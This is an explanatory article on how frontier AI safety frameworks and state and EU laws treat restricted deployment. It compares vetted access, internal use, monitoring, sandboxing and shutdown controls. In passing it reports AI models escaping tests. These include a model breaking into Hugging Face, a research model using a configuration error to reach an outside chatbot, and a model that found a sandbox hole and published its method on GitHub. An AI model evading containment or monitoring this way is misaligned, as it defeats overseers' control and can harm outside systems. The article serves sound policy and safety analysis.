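# Restricted deployment as a risk mitigation in frontier AI safety frameworks and law

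## Background: levels of access, risk thresholds and the rules that apply

Restricted deployment limits the use of an AI model to the developer's own staff, a few named partner organisations, or applicants whom the developer has vetted. Developers use it mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, when they judge that releasing them to everyone would be dangerous or premature. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its Mythos model to a limited group in April 2026. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. In response, the White House briefly explored having the government review such models before release.

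Withholding a model from the public lowers some risks, but how far that counts under the rules depends on three questions. The first is whether limiting access can satisfy a risk threshold, the point at which a policy or law requires stronger protection. The second is whether use by staff or partners counts as deployment, which triggers many legal duties. The third is what a developer must report about a model the public cannot use, and to whom.

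### Levels of access

A new model starts in a research environment, where a small team trains and tests it. The developer decides who can use it, which tools and networks it can reach, and when to switch it off. Internal use begins when the model does real work inside the company, such as writing code or running experiments. The developer still controls every account and log, but the model now acts on important systems and can do damage there before anyone outside the company knows the model exists.

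Partner access lets named outside organisations use the model. The weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, normally stay on servers that the developer owns or rents. The developer picks the partners, writes the contracts, can filter and log requests, and can end a partner's access. However, it cannot see what happens to the outputs, and it depends on each partner's security and choice of staff. A programme for vetted applicants extends access further, to people and organisations the developer may never have dealt with. The developer sets the criteria for entry, so its control is about as good as its checks on who is applying and why.

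With general access, anyone can sign up to use the model through an app or a programming interface that lets customers' software call it. The developer mostly no longer chooses its users, but it can still filter answers, watch for misuse, ban accounts and withdraw the model. If the developer makes the weights downloadable, it loses these controls and has little more than a licence to rely on. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, retrain it until it stops refusing requests, and pass it on.

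A developer can quickly restrict a model from general access to partner access, but it cannot recall weights once they have been published or stolen. The difficulty of recovering stolen weights helps explain why CSIS found security measures in nearly all of the nine laws, bills and codes it compared. Access levels can also overlap. For example, a company may offer the public a heavily filtered version of a model while vetted specialists use the same model with fewer filters.

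### Capability thresholds, safeguards and residual risk

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as a filter, monitoring, security for the model weights, or a limit on who has access. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

Suppose a company's policy sets a threshold at the ability to guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus, and tests show that its new model can do this. The model has crossed the threshold even if the company limits who can use it, because limiting access doesn't change what the model can do.

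The residual risk does change, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten million people have general access, one in a million of them wants to make such a virus, and a filter stops nine in ten attempts. On average, one person gets the help. Now suppose the company admits only a thousand researchers and turns the filter off because they need the answers for their work. Even if the vetting catches nobody, the expected number of people who get the help falls from 1 to 0.001.

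That sum leaves out the dangers that do not depend on the number of users. A thief can copy the weights from the company's servers whether or not the model has customers, and a model that deceives its overseers can do so while only staff use it. The state laws account for such dangers. The amended text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), as published by the New York State Senate, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Qualifying incidents include a model evading its developer's control, a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, and a model carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight.

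The same restriction can count for much more under some rules than others. A rule about capability requires specified safeguards for any model that can do certain things. Restricting deployment helps satisfy it only if restriction is one of those safeguards, or if they are required only on release. A rule about remaining risk allows a developer to go ahead only if the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. Restriction counts directly towards meeting that rule, and the argument is over how much it reduces the risk.

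New York's RAISE Act originally prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This was a rule about remaining risk. The amendment replaced the whole article and removed that ban. A large developer must now describe how it defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it applies mitigations, and how it reviews whether those mitigations are adequate before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house. The state doesn't set the thresholds or the amount of risk that may remain.

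### Voluntary frameworks, compliance frameworks and law

Much of the detail therefore sits in documents that the companies write themselves, and these come in two kinds with different legal weight.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for judging and reducing the most severe risks of its models. Anthropic has had one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. In May 2024, twenty leading companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which call for frameworks of this sort. These policies and commitments are voluntary. They bind only the companies that made them, and a company can change its own.

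A compliance framework is a separate document in which a developer sets out how it meets a specific law. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to cover that law and other regulatory requirements. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a statement of what it considers best practice, even where that differs from what regulators ask for. OpenAI (2026) likewise published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to address California's law and the EU's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach, including internal practices that go beyond legal requirements.

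The split matters because the state laws attach legal consequences to a published framework. California lets a company choose its standards and methods but requires it to follow what it has written, as Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. In New York, the attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for each later one, when a large developer breaks its own framework. A pledge to restrict a dangerous model to staff is therefore enforceable if it is in the compliance framework, but much harder to enforce if it is only in the voluntary policy. Enforcement may still be possible in the second case, because New York's RAISE Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and the wording of that ban could cover a false claim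 in any document.

Law binds every developer within its scope, whatever the developer has promised. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but providers of general-purpose models that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Providers that don't sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate compliance in other ways.

### Who the laws cover, and since when

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, was the first US statute aimed at frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must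 publish a report when it deploys a new model, but only large ones must publish a framework.

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same two limits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and its amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act on 17 November, and that large developers must register by 1 January 2027.

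Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, as WGLT reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). It also copies California's template, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), its main addition is a yearly independent third-party audit, which neither California nor New York requires. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report from late October, lists these three states as having enacted frontier AI laws. Similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still pending when CSIS surveyed the field in June.

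The EU AI Act sets lower thresholds. According to CSIS, basic duties such as technical documentation and a copyright policy apply from 10²³ operations. At 10²⁵, a tenth of the American figure, a model becomes what the Act calls a model with systemic risk and falls under its strictest duties for general-purpose models. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European AI Office, which supervises these models, can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk.

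| Rule | Whom it covers | Start | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Providers of general-purpose models at or above 10²⁵ operations, or that the AI Office designates | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | In force |
| EU code of practice | Providers that sign it | Published July 2025 | Voluntary |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | 1 January 2026 | In force |
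| RAISE Act (New York) | Same limits | 1 January 2027 | Signed and amended; registration open |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same limits | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Signed |

The number of models above these thresholds is uncertain. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The count of three is probably too low, since developers seldom publish their training compute and Anthropic, which has no model among the three, has still written a compliance framework for SB 53.

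The state definitions of a frontier developer depend on training, so a company that trains a model above the limit and never shows it to an outsider is still a frontier developer, even if some of its duties begin only when it deploys. Most of the EU Act's duties depend on a model or system being placed on the market, which means first made available in the Union, so holding a model back may affect whether those duties arise at all.

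### Federal moves to override state law

Congress can override state law by statute (preemption), but it has not done so for frontier AI. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. The main attempts since then have come from the executive branch, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes them as of 29 November. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace a state law like Colorado's AI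 Act wherever the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws in this way, and the courts have not yet settled the question.

CSIS reports that an executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to models before deployment. On 12 June the government also issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The directive is an example of restricted deployment imposed by the government, and it did not change the state laws.

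In June, a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), followed on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it would require frontier developers to adopt risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, with duties that vary by company size. None of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

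As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of what the three state laws (SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315) cover. But one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November that calls for "floor preemption", under which any state law more protective than the federal one would survive. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Broadband Breakfast describes the bill as being rewritten in that direction. It is still unclear who would decide whether a state law is "more protective".

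## How company frameworks credit restricted access

A developer's own framework may let it use lighter safeguards or claim a lower remaining risk if it limits access to a model, and some of the framework's rules may not take effect until release. Anthropic and OpenAI have used all three provisions. Since 2024, both have also become more cautious about how much credit to give restricted access, as their models became able to do serious damage without any outside users.

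### Anthropic's 2024 allowance for trusted users

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set different requirements for public and restricted use. At the time, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model that crossed certain capability thresholds had to meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, a set of protections against misuse. According to the changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), any system with general access had to pass intensive red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards as a determined misuser would. Internal use, safety testing and use by "sufficiently trusted users" instead required a combination of access controls and monitoring.

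Restricting access changes what the developer has to prove. Before general release, it must show that its filters can block misuse by strangers who can try thousands of times and share any trick that works. When only a few dozen vetted researchers have access, the developer can rely on knowing who they are and reading the usage logs, and it can turn off filters that would get in the way of their work.

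Anthropic published plans for this vetting with the 2024 policy. On the policy's update page, Anthropic (2026) describes four layers of protection: access controls, classifiers that scan requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to jailbreaks (ways of getting past the safeguards). If a partner needed the standard safeguards adjusted, Anthropic would judge the partner's overall trustworthiness and whether the intended use was beneficial. It called this vetting a "compensating control", a security auditing term for a measure used in place of one that doesn't suit the case. The plans were explicitly non-binding and set no threshold for either judgment.

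Anthropic extended similar reasoning to its own staff in May 2025. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Anthropic argued that the danger from chemical and biological weapons came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model. It considered a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the filters for any request, more likely than theft to give them that access. It therefore argued that the few employees who might be able to steal the model did not change the risk much.

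That reasoning applies less well to an employee who steals the weights and publishes them. Anthropic argued that this is less likely than a jailbreak but gave no figures. In the same note, it said its main concern at its threshold for automating AI research was a model sabotaging the company from within, a risk that hardly depends on the number of users.

### Version 3.4: an argument in place of a list

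Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 because it had found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The policy now describes the argument a developer should be able to make about a model's risk, and which people that argument has to cover. It no longer uses the 2024 distinction between public and trusted users as a general rule for safeguards. Limited access is now evidence in the argument about risk, and its value depends on the threat.

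The new policy centers on a table that lists, for each threshold, what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own, because if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

The lowest threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers, bug bounties, security controls and "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards", so vetted users face fewer filters.

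At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether through the company's products or through stolen weights. Limiting access greatly strengthens the argument about products, because a developer that serves only vetted laboratories can argue that few dangerous people reach the model. It does almost nothing about theft, so the developer also needs precautions such as central control over the outside software on its machines.

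The next threshold concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic recommends similar measures to a higher standard, including security roughly at SL4, the second-highest of five levels that the research institute RAND has defined for protecting model weights. Vetting is also less reassuring, because a team with millions of dollars could set up a respectable laboratory or recruit someone who already works in one.

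For misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, restricting access can even be counterproductive. The threshold applies when people rely heavily on a model that has wide access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge. Anthropic expects this to arise first in systems used extensively inside major AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and the evidence about their safety. Keeping a model in-house leaves it in that position. Limiting who can use the model therefore matters much less than limiting what the model can reach, which Anthropic suggests doing through compartmentalisation, code review and monitoring of the model's behaviour.

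The highest threshold is automated research and development. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic recommends that a developer at that point be able to argue that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. It includes insiders because internal tools are less restricted than public products and because staff might modify the model without permission. The developer would probably need an internal usage policy, with controls strong enough to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from getting round it.

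This reverses the reasoning of May 2025, which excluded capable insiders because there were few of them. The change makes sense if a single employee could direct as much research labour as a large institute. A developer whose model is past this threshold gets little credit for restricting it to staff, because its safeguards must now cover staff too.

Anthropic's own plan for this threshold is more modest and does not promise to meet the insider standard. The company intends to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for concerning behaviour by people or models, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It firmly commits to delay only in certain competitive situations. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up, it must delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly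 that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if all rivals at that level have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs.

Outside those situations, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk is acceptable. They base this decision on a Risk Report, a regularly published assessment of how much risk remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. Limiting access can lower the remaining risk in that assessment. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that rivals' models make the danger unavoidable, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision.

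Once Anthropic has described a restriction in a Risk Report, the company must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy departures from it. The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. Anthropic can still widen access, as long as it reports the change and makes a strong attempt to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk.

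### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI has kept a more rule-like structure. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High level of a dangerous capability until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model in development reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

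At High, a company can hold a model back while it finishes the safeguards. At Critical, holding the model back no longer postpones the duty to finish them. The reason is easy to see in cybersecurity, where OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model as able to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Such a model could do its damage from a test server, before any release. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

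Restricted access can still be one of the safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists trust-based access among the protections against malicious users, alongside usage monitoring and refusals that withstand jailbreaks. To rely on it, OpenAI has to show that the people who get access will not use the model to cause severe harm. That requires evidence about who the users are, how OpenAI checked them, and whether anyone else could get into their accounts. This evidence does not show what the model might do on its own initiative.

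OpenAI runs at least two restricted-access programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences. It offers their stronger capabilities only to defenders and researchers who have passed a review, and it counts both programmes among its protections because they limit attackers' access. These details come from *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's safeguards by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Such programmes also let the company filter the public version more strictly, since specialists with a legitimate need can apply for restricted access instead.

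A Critical rating does not permanently confine a model to restricted use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026 with Critical ratings for cybersecurity and High ratings for biology and chemistry. The rating determines when safeguards must be in place, but OpenAI judges separately whether they are good enough for release. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The rule does not define "sufficiently" numerically, so the same people also decide how much credit to give for limiting access to a short list of users.

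On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems it is building, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. No replacement seems to have appeared by mid-November. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September, OpenAI said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", referring to structured safety documentation that it would require before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published with the models in November, still uses the High and Critical levels and has a section on internal deployment.

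OpenAI has already put some of the new practice in force without a new framework. It now requires monitoring that samples every token (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) during reinforcement learning on its more capable models, with the aim of raising an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Constantin estimates that this takes roughly 20% more computing, which OpenAI must use before a model has any outside users. OpenAI did not monitor the model that reached Hugging Face in this way because it had underestimated what the model could do. A framework that ties safeguards to a capability level, as this one does, can fail in the same way if the developer underestimates an unreleased model.

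### What OpenAI's compliance framework adds

OpenAI's May 2026 compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, credits restriction more explicitly. It commits the company to choosing safeguards "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy" and to tailoring them to the model's capability and deployment. A model released to ten security firms can therefore have different safeguards from one released to the general public, as long as the remaining risk is acceptable in both cases.

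The capability rating does not depend on the number of users. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and loss of control, but none yet for harmful manipulation. The top tier for cyberattacks closely matches the company's description of the Critical level. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it, as it has done before. The company takes restricted access into account at the next step, when it judges whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable.

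If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further mitigation. If the risk is acceptable with a suitable safety margin, the company may approve continued development and internal use "where applicable", and may deploy the model. This wording suggests that internal use also requires acceptable risk, but the explicit prohibition covers only deployment.

OpenAI also has to write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might make that reasoning stop holding. This could be a useful check on restricted deployment. If the justification for a model depends on it having only ten customers, an expansion to a thousand is an obvious condition to list, and the company would need a new justification before expanding. If the justification cites only "limited access", it would be much harder to tell in advance which expansions would undermine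 it.

OpenAI's processes cover internal use narrowly. They apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases" to models it uses internally, but for internal use they cover only risks from circumventing oversight. That would include a model that evades monitoring or escapes its test environment, but it doesn't obviously include an employee who uses an unreleased model to plan an attack. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes risks from a model's development, storage and use, so the limit comes from the scope of the processes. OpenAI does not list the cases in which they apply to internal use.

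Only the Frontier Governance Framework serves as OpenAI's framework under California's SB 53. The promise to protect a Critical model during development is in the voluntary Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI's stronger commitment on unreleased models is probably harder to enforce.

### Reviews between research, staff use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because they did not yet meet its safety standards.

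During research, a model has very few users and tight controls. It trains without live internet access, inside three layers of isolation: a sandbox that limits its permissions, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary around the whole cluster. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out, and it monitors everything its frontier research models produce. 日本時事新聞 lists OpenAI's reasons for being so strict at this stage. The models have not finished their safety training or reviews, they take huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually, and researchers sometimes run them on a much larger scale than customers do. In one case, OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow.

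Those are reasons not to measure risk by the number of users. One researcher running 10,000 agents may create more risk than thousands of people using a chatbot.

The controls also depend on people acting on them. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work did not stop until two and a half hours after that. A central system called Control Room now stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but this does not shorten the time staff take to decide whether to give the order. OpenAI has removed that delay for escapes onto the internet by having the system pause the work automatically.

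Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for ordinary work outside the isolated environment, for example through a staff version of ChatGPT. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk, because the model's actions can directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. From this point, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on alignment, automatic safeguards and monitoring.

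Before that move, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easy it is to monitor. For instance, a model that writes out its intention to cheat in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that does not. Some tests look for particular failures, such as evading security restrictions. Others replay records of work in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. Employees who use Codex must by default turn on Auto-Review, a tool that assesses potentially dangerous actions and refers them back to the user. OpenAI also applies its classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons, configured as they are for the public, as 日本時事新聞 reports.

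OpenAI applies the same classifiers to its employees as to everyone else. This is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 rule, which, for staff users, accepted access controls and monitoring in place of proof that the safeguards resist attack. Keeping a model internal does let OpenAI delay some of the testing. Before external release, it runs more safety evaluations, has an automated system attack the safeguards again, and reviews the alerts from internal use. It also publishes the results in a system card and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. OpenAI can skip most of these steps for a model it never releases.

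OpenAI also treats restricted use as a way to find problems before more people have access. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Having only a small group of users let OpenAI pause and resume use quickly. But restricting access did not keep all the effects of the model's actions inside the company. In one internal evaluation, the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted its work to a public GitHub repository, where other people copied the method before OpenAI closed the post.

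Giving a few partners access seems to count as external deployment, since partners are outside users. However, OpenAI's description of external deployment is mainly about broad release, with many more users and tasks than before. After release, OpenAI also uses AI agents and human reviewers to investigate misuse across accounts, looking for customers involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or the copying of its models. It can do the same for a small partner programme, probably more thoroughly. But if a partner runs the model for its own customers, OpenAI may see only the partner's account.

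### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks after the Seoul summit of 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and notes that new laws increasingly build on these frameworks. The frameworks that the other five large developers published in 2025 differ considerably on restricted access. Some of these companies have since revised or replaced theirs, so the 2025 versions are a better guide to the range of approaches than to each company's current commitments.

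Google DeepMind expanded its Frontier Safety Framework in 2025 to cover some internal use. The February version required a governance body to accept a safety case, a structured argument that the risk was acceptable, before a model past a critical capability level became generally available. A limited release could therefore go ahead without one. In September the company described its reviews as coming before external launches, and extended them to large-scale internal deployments of models that had reached its thresholds for machine-learning research. The extension did not cover small internal trials or internal use of models that had crossed only the other thresholds.

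Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 required the company to restrict access if a model reached the high-risk level. Only a core research team could use the model, and Meta would not release it until mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate. At the critical level, Meta would stop development and allow access only to a small number of experts. Meta reserved the critical rating for risks that it could not mitigate in the deployment it had planned. A narrower release could therefore change the rating, whereas under OpenAI's approach it can change only the judgement about remaining risk.

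Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 required further review and mitigation before the company deployed a high-risk or critical-risk model. The listed measures included a phased release, starting with defined groups of trusted users so that Microsoft could see how the model performed before general availability. If Microsoft could not sufficiently mitigate a risk, it would pause both development and deployment.

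In a framework from the same month, Amazon committed not to deploy models that exceeded the company's critical capability thresholds without appropriate safeguards. The commitment depended much more on how well the safeguards worked than on who the users were.

In its August 2025 Risk Management Framework, xAI aimed to deploy only systems that answered fewer than one in twenty restricted queries, meaning requests for dangerous help. It also kept the option of offering the full functions of some models only to trusted parties, partners and government agencies. These provisions can conflict, because a version with its filters off for vetted biologists would be meant to answer many of the queries that the limit counts as failures. The company would need either a separate limit for that group or a reason to exempt it.

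### Who may use a model over the threshold

| Company and text | Who may use the model | On what conditions | Is internal use covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Staff, vetted users and the public | Filters against weapons misuse, with exemptions for vetted users; leaders judge the remaining risk against the benefits | Yes, for misalignment and automated research; safeguards against malicious insiders are only a recommendation |
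| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025; rewrite under way) | Outside users, after OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the risk | Safeguards before deployment at High, and during development as well at Critical; vetting of users can be one of them | At Critical, safeguards apply during development whatever the release plans |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Staff, partners or the public, depending on the release strategy | Acceptable remaining risk, with a written justification | "In some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight |
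| OpenAI, three-stage practice (November 2026) | Researchers, then employees, then outside users | A safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move | Yes, with tests beforehand and monitoring of all frontier-model use |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Outside users, after review | A safety case that the company's governance body accepts | Large-scale internal use of models past the machine-learning research thresholds |
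| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | A core research team at high risk; a few experts at critical risk | No release until the risk falls to moderate; development stops at critical | Yes, through limits on which staff have access |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Trusted users first where appropriate, then general access | Further review and mitigation at high or critical risk | Partly: a risk that Microsoft cannot mitigate pauses development too |
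| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) | Users of the deployed model | Appropriate safeguards before deployment | The main commitment concerns deployment |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | The public, with full functions of some models only for trusted parties | Fewer than one in twenty answers to restricted queries | The numerical limit concerns deployment |

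## Whether restriction can satisfy a risk threshold

Limiting access to a model does not bring it back below a capability threshold, so it can help a developer comply only by serving as one of the safeguards required at that threshold, or by lowering the remaining risk where compliance depends on that risk, as it does under the EU's code of practice.

Developers make claims about remaining risk in safety cases, which concern a system's safety "in a given context", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. That context includes who the users are, so a developer can consistently argue that a model is safe enough for fifty security firms and too dangerous for the public. It also includes the work the model does. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats both releasing a system to certain users and applying it to certain real-world tasks as deployment. A safety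 case that names the fifty firms but not the model's tasks and tools therefore omits much of the relevant context.

### The argument for restriction

The case for relying on restricted access has five premises:

1. The severe harm comes through people who use the model.
2. The users the developer has chosen will not cause it.
3. Access stays with those users.
4. The model itself does no severe harm in their hands.
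5. The restriction lasts as long as the danger.

If all five conditions hold, the remaining risk is low enough for the developer to go ahead. None of them has to be certain, but strength in one does not make up for weakness in another, because each blocks a different route to harm. Flawless vetting, for instance, does not stop a thief from copying the weights.

### Whether the harm comes through users

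This premise holds best for biological weapons. A chatbot cannot culture a virus, so an attacker with a laboratory has to do that work. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, OpenAI assumes that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. A developer that denies such attackers access to the model removes most of this risk.

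A cyberattack needs no laboratory, so a model with a network connection and the right tools can carry one out itself, with or without a malicious user. OpenAI therefore plans for two ways Astra could cause severe cyber harm: attackers could use the model, or the model could take actions that nobody authorised. The second risk exists during internal development as well as after release.

A defender of restriction can reply with a narrower claim, that restricted access deals with misuse while other safeguards deal with the model's own actions. This is sound, but the defender then concedes that restriction alone cannot satisfy a threshold that covers both.

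### Whether the chosen users are safe

A developer can vet an organisation without vetting everyone who will use its access. Misuse is harder to identify in cyber defence, because defenders often have to build a working attack to find out whether a flaw is serious. The developer can't tell from the request alone whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI lists use outside an approved scope as a risk among trusted users. It is also concerned about users who spread a harmful project over several sessions, accounts or products so that each step looks acceptable.

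A developer with fifty partners can examine their use far more closely than it could for millions of customers, and the partners have contracts and reputations to lose. The developer can also keep some requests off limits to everyone, as OpenAI does in Daybreak Blue, part of its Daybreak programme. With Daybreak Blue, the model Astra completed 92% of test requests to build a proof-of-concept attack, against 2.4% without it. On a separate set of advanced cyber requests, it fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue. A dishonest partner would therefore gain access to many of the model's capabilities, but not all of them.

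### Whether access stays with them

An attacker who takes over a partner's account gets the partner's looser filters without being vetted. OpenAI counts compromised accounts among its threats and gives Daybreak Blue only to people who have turned on its Advanced Account Security. Everyone else in the same organisation gets the standard version.

Theft of the weights is worse, and limiting the number of customers does not prevent it. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and tightened access to them.

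The model's outputs can leak too. If a partner uses the model to find a flaw in a web browser, someone who steals the file describing the flaw before the browser's maker fixes it can exploit the flaw without access to the model. This damage is limited because the file is useless once enough people have installed the fix, whereas a stolen model can still be used to find new flaws. It therefore makes sense for a developer to put most of its effort into protecting the weights and to require partners to report flaws quickly.

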